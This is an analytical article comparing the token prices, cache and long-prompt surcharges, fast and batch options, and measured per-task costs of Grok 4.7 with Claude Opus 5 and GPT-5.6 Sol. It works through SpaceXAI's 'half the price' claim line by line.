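# Grok 4.7's price and speed compared with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

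## What SpaceXAI announced and what its claims compare

Grok 4.7 is a large language model that reads and writes text and computer code. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released it on 21 September 2026 and advertised it as twice as fast as comparable models at half the price. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July, were close to it in ability. By September, both companies also had stronger models, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic.

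SpaceXAI grew out of xAI. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that Musk folded xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, and agreed to buy Cursor, an AI coding platform, for $60 billion. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and replaced it with Grok 4.7 forty days later. SpaceXAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), describes a new, larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. SpaceXAI weighted those tasks toward problems that take many hours.

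### What a customer pays for

All three companies charge for their models by the token, a unit of text that is usually a few characters long. A bill covers input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens, which are the text the model generates. Input tokens are the text the customer sends, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Cached input tokens are text the customer has sent before, for which the provider charges less because it can reuse stored work. *Grok 4.6*, a page of measurements from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, lists a cache discount of 75 percent for that model.

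Output tokens are the text that the model writes, and they carry the highest price. They include the thinking that a reasoning model writes out before it answers, which the customer may never see. In Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, Grok 4.6 averaged 36,000 output tokens per task, and 19,000 of those were reasoning.

Customers can adjust how much a model thinks through a setting called reasoning effort. The levels are low, medium, high and xhigh, and some models also have max. Higher effort doesn't change the price per token, but it does change how many tokens the model writes, so figures for cost, time or ability mean little without the effort level. SpaceXAI's results table compares Grok 4.7 at xhigh with Grok 4.6 at high, although Artificial Analysis lists an xhigh setting for Grok 4.6 too. Some of the improvement in that table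 may therefore come from extra thinking rather than a better model.

Input tokens accumulate fastest when a model works as an agent. An agent completes a task in many steps. At each step, it calls a tool, such as a program that runs code or opens a file, reads the result, chooses what to do next, and rereads its own history. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported turns and token use on AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects. Grok 4.6 averaged about 53 turns per task and used about half a billion input tokens, while Claude Opus 5 at max effort averaged about 103 turns and used about two billion. Those token totals must cover the whole test, because Grok 4.6 can hold at most 500,000 tokens at a time, and 53 turns at that limit would use less than 27 million. Across the test's 91 tasks, half a billion tokens is roughly 100,000 per turn for Grok 4.6. Much of that is text the agent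 has already sent, so the price of cached input matters a lot to anyone running agents.

Grok 4.6 at xhigh also used far more input tokens than output tokens on a broader set of tests, a recent version of the suite that Artificial Analysis runs. It processed 4.55 billion input tokens and generated 79.9 million output tokens, a ratio of about 57 to 1.

### Three statements about price and speed

SpaceXAI's announcement compares Grok 4.7 with several different baselines, so two press reports of the launch seemed to disagree even though both match the announcement. The news site Decrypt reported that Grok 4.7 has the same price as Grok 4.6, while NewsBytes, another news site, reported twice the speed at half the price. These reports would conflict only if both compared Grok 4.7 with Grok 4.6.

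| SpaceXAI's wording | What it describes | What it is relative to |
|---|---|---|
| "same price and speed" | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 |
| "Twice as fast, at half the price" | Grok 4.7 | "comparable models", which SpaceXAI does not name |
| "twice the output speed at twice the price" | the fast variant of Grok 4.7 | the standard Grok 4.7 |

If Grok 4.7 has the same price and speed as Grok 4.6, then Grok 4.6 already had any advantage it holds over rivals on either measure. No Grok model became cheaper on 21 September. SpaceXAI offered a more capable model at the existing rate of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis noted in August that Grok 4.6 had itself kept the input and output prices of Grok 4.5, while the price of cached input rose from $0.30 to $0.50 per million tokens.

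Existing Grok customers pay the same rate per token for Grok 4.7 as before, so "half the price" does not mean a smaller bill for them. Their bills could even grow. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.7 as a model that "works longer on difficult tasks", and longer work generally uses more tokens.

The fast variant is the same model, which SpaceXAI serves at a higher output speed for a higher price. SpaceXAI advertises the standard version as twice as fast as its rivals at half their price, and the fast variant as twice as fast as the standard version at twice its price. If these ratios hold, the fast variant would be four times as fast as the rivals at the same price. Customers would therefore have to choose between the half price and the fourfold speed.

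### Which models are comparable

SpaceXAI doesn't specify in its slogan which models it is comparing Grok 4.7 with, and the rest of the announcement only partly clarifies this. The results table lists token prices for two rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol's input price is $4, exactly double Grok 4.7's. Every other price gap in the table is wider, and "half the price" greatly understates the gap with Fable 5.1.

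Claude Opus 5 is missing from the table. It appears only in a chart that plots scores on CursorBench 4.0, a test of long coding tasks, against the average cost per task. The test is named after Cursor, the company Musk had agreed to buy, so it provides little independent check on SpaceXAI's claims.

The slogan fails for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller Anthropic model on the same chart. Artificial Analysis lists it at $2 per million input tokens, the same as Grok 4.7, and $10 per million output tokens. SpaceXAI could fairly answer that Sonnet 5 is not a comparable model, since it scored 32 on the tester's overall index, while even the older Grok 4.6 scored 44. But then the claim depends mostly on which models count as comparable. Grok 4.7's price advantage shrinks or disappears against weaker models and is far larger than half against the strongest ones.

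The announcement gives no speed figure for any model, including Grok 4.7, and doesn't name the baseline for its speed ratio. By contrast, readers can check the price ratio for at least two rivals against the table on the same page.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are nonetheless a good baseline. Musk forecast that Grok 4.7 would be about level with Opus 5, though not with the newer Opus 5.1, and that each model would have its own strengths. Pillai's *Cheap Intelligence*, published in Open Magazine on 27 September, quotes that forecast and similarly reports that Grok 4.7's test results are close to those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but clearly below those of Fable and Astra. When Artificial Analysis assessed Grok 4.6 in August, it called Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the comparison that matters for buyers, because both scored within two points of Grok 4.6.

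Pillai's article makes a more cautious price claim than SpaceXAI does. It describes Grok 4.7's output tokens as substantially cheaper than those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but gives no ratio or other figures and makes no claim about speed. Pillai adds that Chinese models remain the cheapest of all, though many markets distrust them over privacy and security. On that account, Grok 4.7 is the cheap option only among American frontier models.

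Other outlets reported the slogan with varying care. Caijing's *Grok4.7模型正式发布* (2026), a brief Chinese news item from the morning after the launch, attributes the claim to the company and keeps the baseline, giving it as twice the inference speed of comparable models of the same type at half their price. Daws (2026), in *SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 targets coding at reduced token cost*, changed it to "half the operating cost of rival systems". This is a different and stronger claim, because SpaceXAI's slogan concerns price, which it lists per token, while operating cost also depends on how many tokens a model uses. A model with half the token price costs the same to run if it needs twice as many tokens.

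### The Intelligence Index and its versions

Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, which scores models from all three makers on one scale. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, a weighted average of nine tests in four groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Each group counts for a quarter of the score.

Four tests carry 15 percent each:

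- AA-Briefcase, in which an agent has up to 500 turns to complete a piece of a simulated business project from a large pile of emails, spreadsheets and other files
- FrontierCode 2.0, which asks for changes to open-source software
- Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks that the model carries out by typing commands
- AA-Omniscience, 3,000 factual questions that reward a model for knowing the answer and, separately, for not inventing one

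The remaining 40 percent covers general terminal work, hard physics problems, difficult exam-style questions, automated office workflows and reading long PDFs. Several of the tests have harsh grading. In the workflow test, for instance, a model that breaks any of a task's guardrails scores zero on that task, however much of it the model finished.

Unlike the rest, AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is calculated from pairwise comparisons, as in chess. The difference between two ratings implies how often one side should win. Artificial Analysis converts the rating with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to between 0 and 1. A model rated 1500 scores 0.5, which adds 7.5 points to its Index.

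Artificial Analysis uses Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to judge the pairwise comparisons in AA-Briefcase. This is slightly awkward here because the judges include two of the models being compared but no Grok model. Artificial Analysis uses several judges to reduce bias toward a judge's own model family. Any remaining bias would favour Grok's rivals, but it could not move the Index far, because the comparisons are only part of one test with a 15 percent weight.

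The larger trap is the version number. Artificial Analysis rebuilds the Index often, and one model can have very different scores within a few months. Grok 4.6 shows how different:

| Index version | Period | Reasoning effort | Grok 4.6's score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | high | 61 | $0.84 |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | high | 44 | $1.86 |
| 5.0.2 | late 2026 | xhigh | 31 | $4.68 |

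Grok 4.6's scores fell because the tests got harder, not because the model got worse. Lower reasoning effort doesn't explain the last fall, since the lowest score comes from the highest setting. The costs also need to be compared with caution. SpaceXAI charged $2 and $6 per million tokens throughout, but the measured cost of a task rose more than fivefold, partly because the later test versions contain heavier work and partly because xhigh uses more tokens.

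Part of the drop came from replacing one test. Until September the Index included Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which Grok 4.6 had scored 88.4 percent. Version 4.3 replaced it with Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Grok 4.6 scored 21 percent. Each test had a weight of 10 percent, so the change lowered Grok 4.6's Index score by 6.7 points. Grok 4.6 did better on the office workflows that replaced a banking customer-service test in the same update, which raised its score by a little under one point. Most of the remaining drop came with version 4.2 earlier in September, when Artificial Analysis removed one older test, added AA-Briefcase and the PDF test, and changed the weights.

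Artificial Analysis revises its tests partly because of saturation, which occurs when the best models score too close to full marks for a test to distinguish them. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped one test for this reason in June. VentureBeat reported that an earlier overhaul, in January, had lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below. Companies can also tune their models to public questions, so in version 4.3 Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40 to 45 percent. Even small updates can change the scores, which rose slightly when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1 on 6 August, mainly to improve its grading.

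Version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's scale lowered the models' scores by different amounts, so older scores cannot be converted by subtracting a fixed number. In August, Opus 5 scored 63, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 each scored 61. On version 4.3, Opus 5 fell 12 points to 51 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell 14 to 47, both at max effort, while Grok 4.6 fell 17 to 44. Grok 4.6 therefore went from a tie with GPT-5.6 Sol to three points behind it, and from two points behind Opus 5 to seven. Version 4.3 was in use in September, when SpaceXAI called Grok 4.7 the equal in class of models it did not name.

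## Token prices of the three models

When SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.7, the model's input and output tokens cost at most half as much as those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but its cached input tokens were no cheaper. The table gives the makers' standard prices on 21 September 2026, in dollars per million tokens.

| | Grok 4.7 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
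| Cached input | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| Output | $6.00 | $25.00 | $20.00 |
| Storing text in the cache | no separate charge listed | $6.25 for 5 minutes, $10.00 for an hour | $5.00 |
| Context window | 500,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens | 1,050,000 tokens |
| Rates for long prompts (input / output) | $4.00 / $12.00 from 200,000 tokens | no surcharge | $8.00 / $30.00 above 272,000 tokens |

The Grok prices come from *Key Information*, a price page that SpaceXAI publishes under a newer form of its name, SpaceXSI. The company last updated the page on 10 October, but Mem0, which sells memory software for AI agents, recorded the same rates on 25 September. The Opus 5 prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card that took effect on 31 August, and match those that Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported at the model's release in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes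 the Sol rates as promotional and available at least through 21 November. Sol previously cost $5 for input and $30 for output.

The context window is the most text a model can hold at once, including its answer. Sol's window holds up to 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. A customer can send a 600,000-token prompt whole to Opus 5 or Sol, but would have to shorten or split it for Grok 4.7.

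### Testing "half the price" line by line

Grok's input price is exactly 50 percent of Sol's and 40 percent of Opus 5's. Its output price is 30 percent of Sol's and 24 percent of Opus 5's. SpaceXAI's slogan is therefore accurate for both rivals on the two prices that companies usually advertise, though it understates the difference in output prices.

For cached input, Grok 4.7 costs the same as Claude Opus 5 and 25 percent more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI take 90 percent off the input price when they can reuse stored text, while SpaceXAI takes off only 75 percent, which cancels out Grok's lower regular input price.

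Before the increase that Artificial Analysis noted in August, Grok's cached input cost $0.30, which would have undercut both rivals. SpaceXAI still sells Grok 4.5 at that rate, although Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists $0.50 for the older model too.

Grok has the advantage on cache storage charges. Anthropic and OpenAI charge 25 percent more than the normal input price to put text in the cache. Anthropic keeps it there for five minutes at that rate, or for an hour at double the normal input price. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the five-minute option pays for itself after the cached text is read once, and the one-hour option after it is read twice.

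If an agent loads a 100,000-token document and rereads it from the cache at every step, Grok costs $0.20 for the first reading and $0.05 for each rereading. Opus 5 costs about $0.63 and then $0.05, so it stays about 43 cents more expensive than Grok. Sol costs $0.50 and then $0.04, so it starts 30 cents more expensive than Grok, but the difference shrinks by a cent with each rereading and disappears after 30. Grok 4.6 averaged about 53 turns per task on AA-Briefcase, so an agent on a long job could easily reread the document more than 30 times. Grok would still be much cheaper for the agent's output.

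### One price for a mix of tokens

A blended price combines the three rates into one by assuming a mix of tokens. Artificial Analysis assumes seven parts cached input, two parts input and one part output. For Grok 4.7, this gives:

0.7 × $0.50 + 0.2 × $2.00 + 0.1 × $6.00 = $1.35 per million tokens

The same calculation gives $3.85 for Opus 5, the figure in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5*, and $3.08 for Sol. Grok's blended price is 35 percent of Opus 5's and 44 percent of Sol's. Output makes up only a tenth of the tokens but accounts for $1.90 of the $2.50 gap with Opus 5 and $1.40 of the $1.73 gap with Sol.

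These blended prices leave out storage charges. If a customer paid to store all of the fresh input, Opus 5 would rise to $4.10 and Sol to $3.28, which makes Grok look slightly better. The choice of mix matters more, as three examples show:

| Mix of tokens | Grok 4.7 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok's price relative to Opus 5 | Grok's price relative to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts input to one part output, no caching | $3.00 | $10.00 | $8.00 | 30% | 38% |
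| Seven parts cached input, two input, one output | $1.35 | $3.85 | $3.08 | 35% | 44% |
| 57 parts input to one part output, 90% of the input cached | $0.74 | $1.49 | $1.19 | 50% | 62% |

The first mix is an older convention that Artificial Analysis still uses to sort models into price classes. The last mix approximates an agent's token use, based on Grok 4.6's input-to-output ratio at xhigh on Artificial Analysis's test suite. It assumes that 90 percent of the input came from the cache and that the customer paid to cache the rest. The 90 percent is a guess, and a higher share would narrow Grok's advantage further.

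For Sol, there is a simple rule for when "half the price" holds. Let c, i and o be the numbers of cached input, input and output tokens. Without storage charges, Grok costs at most half as much as Sol when

0.5c + 2i + 6o ≤ ½ (0.4c + 4i + 20o)

The input terms cancel because Grok's input price is exactly half of Sol's. This leaves 0.3c ≤ 4o, so the claim holds if the model writes at least one token for about every 13 it rereads from the cache. A chatbot that writes long answers to short questions easily meets this condition, but an agent that rereads 50 tokens for each one it writes does not. Sol's storage charges bring Grok's cost for such an agent somewhat closer to half of Sol's.

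### The 200,000-token threshold

These ratios apply to prompts under 200,000 tokens. Once a prompt reaches that length, SpaceXAI doubles the price of every token in the request, including the first 200,000 and the answer. Input then costs $4, cached input $1 and output $12.

OpenAI has a similar rule for Sol, but it has a higher threshold of 272,000 input tokens and multiplies the output price by 1.5 rather than 2. Anthropic has no surcharge for Opus 5, so a 900,000-token prompt costs the same per token as a 9,000-token one.

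The table shows the cost of one request with 5,000 output tokens. In the last two rows, all but 10,000 of the prompt tokens come from the cache, and the cost includes storing those 10,000 if the model's maker charges for storage.

| Prompt | Grok 4.7 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190,000 tokens, none cached | $0.41 | $1.08 | $0.86 |
| 210,000 tokens, none cached | $0.90 | $1.18 | $0.94 |
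| 300,000 tokens, none cached | $1.26 | $1.63 | $2.55 |
| 190,000 tokens, 180,000 of them cached | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.22 |
| 210,000 tokens, 200,000 of them cached | $0.30 | $0.29 | $0.23 |

At 190,000 uncached tokens, a Grok request costs $0.41, less than half as much as with either rival. At 210,000 tokens, Grok's surcharge applies and the request costs $0.90, only four cents less than with Sol. Mem0, which sells software that shortens prompts and so has a reason to stress the increase, correctly calculates that the same request would have cost $0.45 at Grok's standard rates. At 300,000 tokens, Sol's surcharge also applies, and Grok costs about half as much as Sol but more than three quarters as much as Opus 5.

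With caching, Grok is the cheapest of the three for the 190,000-token prompt and the most expensive for the 210,000-token one. For the longer prompt, its cached input costs $1 per million tokens, twice Opus 5's price and two and a half times Sol's, and there is too little output for Grok's lower output price to make up the difference.

This matters for agents because their prompts grow as they work. Grok 4.6, which has the same threshold as Grok 4.7, averaged roughly 100,000 input tokens per turn on AA-Briefcase. If the history grew evenly from almost nothing, it would have ended near 200,000 tokens. Real runs are less regular, but a long office project could plausibly reach the higher rates in its last steps.

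Customers can stay below the threshold by keeping prompts short. SpaceXAI's *Release Notes* describe a function, available since May, that condenses a long conversation so an agent can continue from the shorter version. The threshold also depends on where the customer buys the model. Cursor charges the double rates only above 256,000 input tokens, so a 210,000-token request there would cost $0.45 at its listed rates.

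### Paying more for speed or location, and less for waiting

The fast variant of Grok 4.7 costs $4 for input, $1 for cached input and $12 for output. For long prompts the prices are $6, $1.50 and $18, three times the standard variant's short-prompt rates. SpaceXAI sells the fast variant only in Cursor and in its own coding tool, Grok Build, whose free tier doesn't include it. Developers can't buy it through SpaceXAI's public API for use in their own products.

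Grok 4.7's fast variant has the same input price as standard GPT-5.6 Sol, but its cached input costs two and a half times as much and its output costs 40 percent less. At the 7:2:1 mix, its blended price is $2.70, which is 88 percent of standard Sol's and 70 percent of standard Opus 5's. Even at double the price of standard Grok 4.7, the fast variant therefore costs less per token than either rival at its normal speed, unless cached input dominates the bill.

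Anthropic also sells a fast mode for Opus 5, at $10 for input and $50 for output. The fast versions of Opus 5 and Grok each cost double the standard price, so the price ratio between the two models is the same in either mode. Anthropic offers its fast mode through its API as a research preview, and Cursor also supports it.

SpaceXAI's API customers can instead pay double for priority processing, which shortens the wait before a request starts running by moving it ahead in the queue. On short prompts, this costs the same as the fast variant, which runs on faster infrastructure.

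SpaceXAI and Anthropic both charge 10 percent more for every type of token when data must be processed inside the United States, so the two models' relative prices stay the same. With this premium, Grok 4.7 costs $2.20 for input, $0.55 for cached input and $6.60 for output, and Opus 5 costs $5.50, $0.55 and $27.50.

Anthropic takes 50 percent off for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. This lowers Opus 5 to $2.50 for input, $0.25 for cached input and $12.50 for output. SpaceXAI gives a 20 percent batch discount on some older models but, according to Mem0, none on Grok 4.7. For batch work, Grok's input therefore costs 80 percent as much as Opus 5's, its output 48 percent as much, and its cached input twice as much. The blended price of Opus 5 falls to about $1.93, and Grok's $1.35 is 70 percent of that. SpaceXAI's slogan holds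 for batch work only on output, and narrowly.

Agents can also add charges that aren't based on tokens. SpaceXAI charges $5 for a thousand web searches and Anthropic charges $10, so searches with Grok cost half as much, before counting the tokens in the search results.

### Whether a token is the same amount of text

Prices per token are comparable between two companies only if their tokens hold about the same amount of text. Each model has a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, and different tokenizers can cut the same page into different numbers of tokens. If two models charge the same price per token, the one that needs more tokens for a page costs more per page.

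Anthropic changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, a predecessor of Opus 5. It told customers that the same input could produce between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content. The price per token didn't change, so the same text could cost up to 35 percent more.

OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* measured this in real traffic. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many companies' models and counts every request with its own tokenizer, so it could compare Anthropic's count with its own before and after the change. For prompts above 10,000 tokens, Opus 4.7's tokenizer produced 32 to 34 percent more tokens than Opus 4.6's for equivalent text, near the top of Anthropic's range. For smaller prompts the increase was 42 to 45 percent, above that range. OpenRouter cautions that it compared ratios across different requests rather than running both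 tokenizers on identical text, so differences in what customers sent could explain part of the result.

Opus 5 appears to have kept the newer tokenizer. According to Anthropic, the definition of a standard tool for running commands adds 244 tokens to a request for Opus 4.6 and earlier models, and 325 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. If the definition is the same for all of them, the newer tokenizer produces 33 percent more tokens for that text, almost exactly the increase OpenRouter found for large prompts.

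This makes Opus 5 more expensive per page than Opus 4.6 was, but it doesn't show how Opus 5 compares with Grok 4.7 or Sol. OpenRouter's tokenizer generally produces fewer tokens than Anthropic's, and Opus 4.7's count was about 1.73 times OpenRouter's for prompts above 128,000 tokens. But that tokenizer is neither SpaceXAI's nor OpenAI's, and none of the three makers compares its token counts with a competitor's on its price page.

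If Opus 5 needed 1.3 times as many tokens as Grok 4.7 for the same text, Grok's input would cost 31 percent as much per page as Opus's, instead of 40 percent, and its cached input would be 23 percent cheaper instead of equal. If Grok needed more tokens than Opus, the gap in input cost would shrink. Customers can compare token counts for their own documents using Anthropic's token-counting service and SpaceXAI's tokenizer page, which has been available since December 2024.

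## What a finished task costs

Franzen (2026) argued on launch day, in *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing*, that companies running agents should care less about Grok 4.7's token rates than about the cost of successfully finishing a task.

To find the cost of a task, multiply the number of tokens of each kind by its price and add up the results. If c, i and o are the numbers of cached input, fresh input and output tokens, in millions, the standard rates give these costs in dollars:

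- Grok 4.7: 0.5c + 2i + 6o
- Claude Opus 5: 0.5c + 5i + 25o
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.4c + 4i + 20o

Higher reasoning effort raises o and tends to make an agent take more steps. More steps raise c sharply, because the agent rereads its history at each one. If each step adds a tokens to the history, an agent that takes n steps rereads a × n(n − 1)/2 tokens in total, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the rereading. With 2,000 new tokens per step, the total is 2.45 million tokens after 50 steps and 9.9 million after 100.

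### One agent task on three models

Suppose an agent uses 1,000,000 cached input tokens, 100,000 fresh input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, and every request stays below the threshold for long-prompt rates. Leaving out charges for storing text in the cache, the task costs:

| | Tokens | Grok 4.7 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1,000,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.40 |
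| Fresh input | 100,000 | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| Output | 50,000 | $0.30 | $1.25 | $1.00 |
| Total | 1,150,000 | $1.00 | $2.25 | $1.80 |

Grok costs 44 percent as much as Opus 5 and 56 percent as much as Sol, so "half the price" is accurate for Opus 5 but slightly overstates the saving over Sol. If the agent cached all of its fresh input, the totals would rise to about $2.38 for Opus 5 and $1.90 for Sol. Output makes up only 4 percent of the tokens here but more than half of the bill for both Opus 5 and Sol.

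This comparison assumes that all three models use the same number of tokens, which they rarely do. The next table shows how many times more tokens Grok could use before it cost as much as a rival using the original amounts.

| Tokens that Grok uses more of | Same cost as Opus 5 | Same cost as Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 2.25 times | 1.8 times |
| Cached input only | 3.5 times | 2.6 times |
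| Fresh input only | 7.3 times | 5 times |
| Output only | 5.2 times | 3.7 times |

Grok could therefore use far more reasoning tokens than Opus 5 or Sol and still be cheaper, as long as the extra reasoning didn't add steps. Extra steps reduce its price advantage much faster. An agent whose history grows evenly to 150,000 tokens over 14 steps would reread about a million tokens, roughly as in the example. If Grok needed 28 steps of the same size, it would reread about four million, and its bill would triple to $3.03, more than either rival's bill for 14 steps. The actual bill would be even higher, because roughly the last third of the requests would exceed 200,000 tokens and cost double.

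### Paying for failed attempts

The formula gives the cost of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. A customer who retries until the work is right pays, on average, the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026), a piece of investor research, calculates this for attempts with 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens. An attempt with Grok 4.5, which had the same input and output prices as Grok 4.7, costs $0.19. A completed task costs $0.21 if 90 percent of attempts succeed and $0.30 if 65 percent do.

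Retries alone would rarely cancel out Grok's lower price. But failures also cost money beyond tokens, since someone has to notice the mistake and deal with it. PitchBook applies a failure cost of $17. Suppose a company pays that for each failed attempt, and Opus 5 succeeds 90 percent of the time on the agent task above. Each completed task then costs $4.39 with Opus 5, including $2.50 for tokens and $1.89 for failures. Grok would have to succeed at least 84 percent of the time to cost less, even though each of its attempts costs less than half as much.

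The $17 is an assumption, and the right figure depends on the work. A failed batch of test code may cost almost nothing, while an error in a contract could cost far more than $17. The average bills below include unsuccessful attempts but not any losses those failures cause.

### How Grok 4.7's costs compare with Grok 4.6's

The Intelligence Index's cost per task is a weighted average across its tests. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 cost about $3.74 per task at xhigh effort on version 4.3.2 of the index. That is about twice the $1.86 that Artificial Analysis lists for Grok 4.6 at high effort, its default.

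The cost per task doubled from $1.86 to $3.74 because both the model and the effort setting changed. With both models at high effort, Digital Matters puts the increase at about 47 percent, which implies roughly $2.73 per task for Grok 4.7. Raising the effort to xhigh adds the remaining dollar. Since SpaceXAI didn't change its rates, the whole increase comes from how Grok 4.7 uses tokens.

Digital Matters attributes the 47 percent increase in cost to output, reporting that Grok 4.7 wrote about twice as many output tokens as Grok 4.6 on the same work. That is probably only a small part of the explanation. Grok 4.6 averaged 36,000 output tokens per task, which cost $0.22 at the standard rate, or 12 percent of the $1.86 total. Over the full set of tests, it wrote 94 million output tokens, which cost $564, or 24 percent of the $2,352 total. Doubling the output would therefore raise the cost by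 only 12 to 24 percent at standard rates.

Most of the rest must come from input. Grok 4.7 probably takes more steps, rereads more history and crosses the 200,000-token threshold more often. Limiting the length of Grok's answers would therefore save customers little, but shortening the history it carries from step to step could save them a lot.

Input can strongly affect what a task costs. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 44,000 tokens per task, more than Grok 4.6, and its output tokens cost $10 per million, compared with $6 for Grok. Its average task still cost slightly less than Grok's, at $1.79. The two models charge the same for fresh input, but cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens with Sonnet 5 and $0.50 with Grok. Sonnet 5 may also have used fewer input tokens.

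### Grok, Opus 5 and Sol on the same version of the Index

Costs are comparable only within the same version of the Index, because the heavier tests in later versions raised costs by different amounts for different models. The cost of Grok 4.6 at high rose 2.2-fold between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3. The cost of Opus 5 at low had risen 2.6-fold by version 4.3.2, from $0.43 to $1.10.

The summer versions allow a comparison with Grok 4.6. Botmonster Tech's *Grok 4.6 undercuts Claude and GPT and still keeps pace* (2026) gives $0.84 per task for Grok 4.6 and $2.03 for Opus 5. Grok cost 41 percent as much, close to what the token prices alone suggest.

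Sol was a much closer competitor. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured $1.04 per task for Sol at max effort, when its tokens still cost $5 for input and $30 for output. Another July report from Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Sol wrote about 15,000 output tokens per task, which would have cost $0.45. If the other $0.59 was input, Sol's later prices would lower the total to about $0.77. That is less than Grok 4.6's $0.84, even though Grok's input and output tokens each cost at most half as much as Sol's. Sol most likely used far fewer tokens. The two figures come from slightly different versions of the Index, 4.1 and 4.1.1, but the update mainly changed the grading.

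Sol was also cheaper than Grok 4.6 at low effort on version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis reported a cost per task of $0.18 for Sol (*Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*), $0.25 for Grok 4.6 (*Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5*) and $0.43 for Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*). On version 4.3.2, Sol at low effort cost $0.26, against $1.10 for Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*). However, low effort means different things for different models, and Sol does very little thinking at that setting.

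Grok models used far fewer tokens earlier in the summer. Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task in July, when Artificial Analysis (2026) counted about 14,000 output tokens per task, about as few as Sol. Grok 4.6 cost 2.7 times as much on nearly the same tests, partly because SpaceXAI had raised the price of cached input. Grok 4.7 then cost 47 percent more than Grok 4.6 on a later version of the tests. Together, the two increases suggest that the cost of a typical task with Grok's newest model roughly quadrupled between July and September, while the advertised prices stayed at $2 and $6. The estimate is rough because the second increase was measured on heavier tests than the first.

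Version 5 of the Index includes both Grok 4.7 and Opus 5. The Grok figures come from Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI*.

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task | Cost relative to Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (low) | 31 | $2.92 | 25% |
| Grok 4.6 (xhigh) | 31 | $4.68 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 (high) | 35 | $6.18 | 52% |
| Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | 35 | $7.77 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 44 | $11.82 | 100% |

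At its default effort, Grok 4.7 costs about half as much per task as Opus 5 at max, almost exactly matching SpaceXAI's slogan. At xhigh, the setting behind most of SpaceXAI's advertised scores, it costs two thirds as much. Grok 4.7 scores nine points lower than Opus 5 at either setting, so its cheaper results are often worse.

Grok 4.6 at xhigh cost 40 percent as much as Opus 5. Grok 4.7 costs 66 percent more than Grok 4.6 at the same setting, which removes much of the cost advantage over Opus 5. Opus 5 also uses many tokens. At max, it wrote 128 million output tokens over the version 5 tests, 60 percent more than Grok 4.6 did at xhigh.

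A customer satisfied with Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort could still save money by switching to Grok 4.7, which reaches the same score of 31 at low effort for $2.92, 38 percent less. Whether Grok 4.7 is more expensive therefore depends on whether the customer keeps the same effort setting or the same quality of work.

### Who runs CursorBench

SpaceXAI's own evidence on task costs comes from CursorBench 4.0. Epoch AI, a research group, describes CursorBench as Cursor's internal test suite for coding agents. Cursor takes the tasks from real sessions in its coding software, where requests are often ambiguous and may require changes to several files. Version 4.0 added longer problems, including large edits, investigations and reorganizations of existing code.

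Cursor calculates the average cost per task by applying each model's published prices to the tokens it used. This includes charges for writing to the cache, which add to the cost of using Opus 5 and Sol but not Grok. Cursor also warns that small differences in scores may not be meaningful.

Cursor has a financial interest in the result because Musk has agreed to buy it. It had also worked with SpaceXAI before Grok 4.7, and Artificial Analysis congratulated both companies when Grok 4.5 came out in July. In a note on CursorBench 3.2, the previous version of the test, Cursor disclosed that some data had been included in training, apparently for Grok 4.5. It said the effect on scores was unclear and that it had removed the data for future models. If the removal was complete, Grok 4.7 should not have had any advantage from it.

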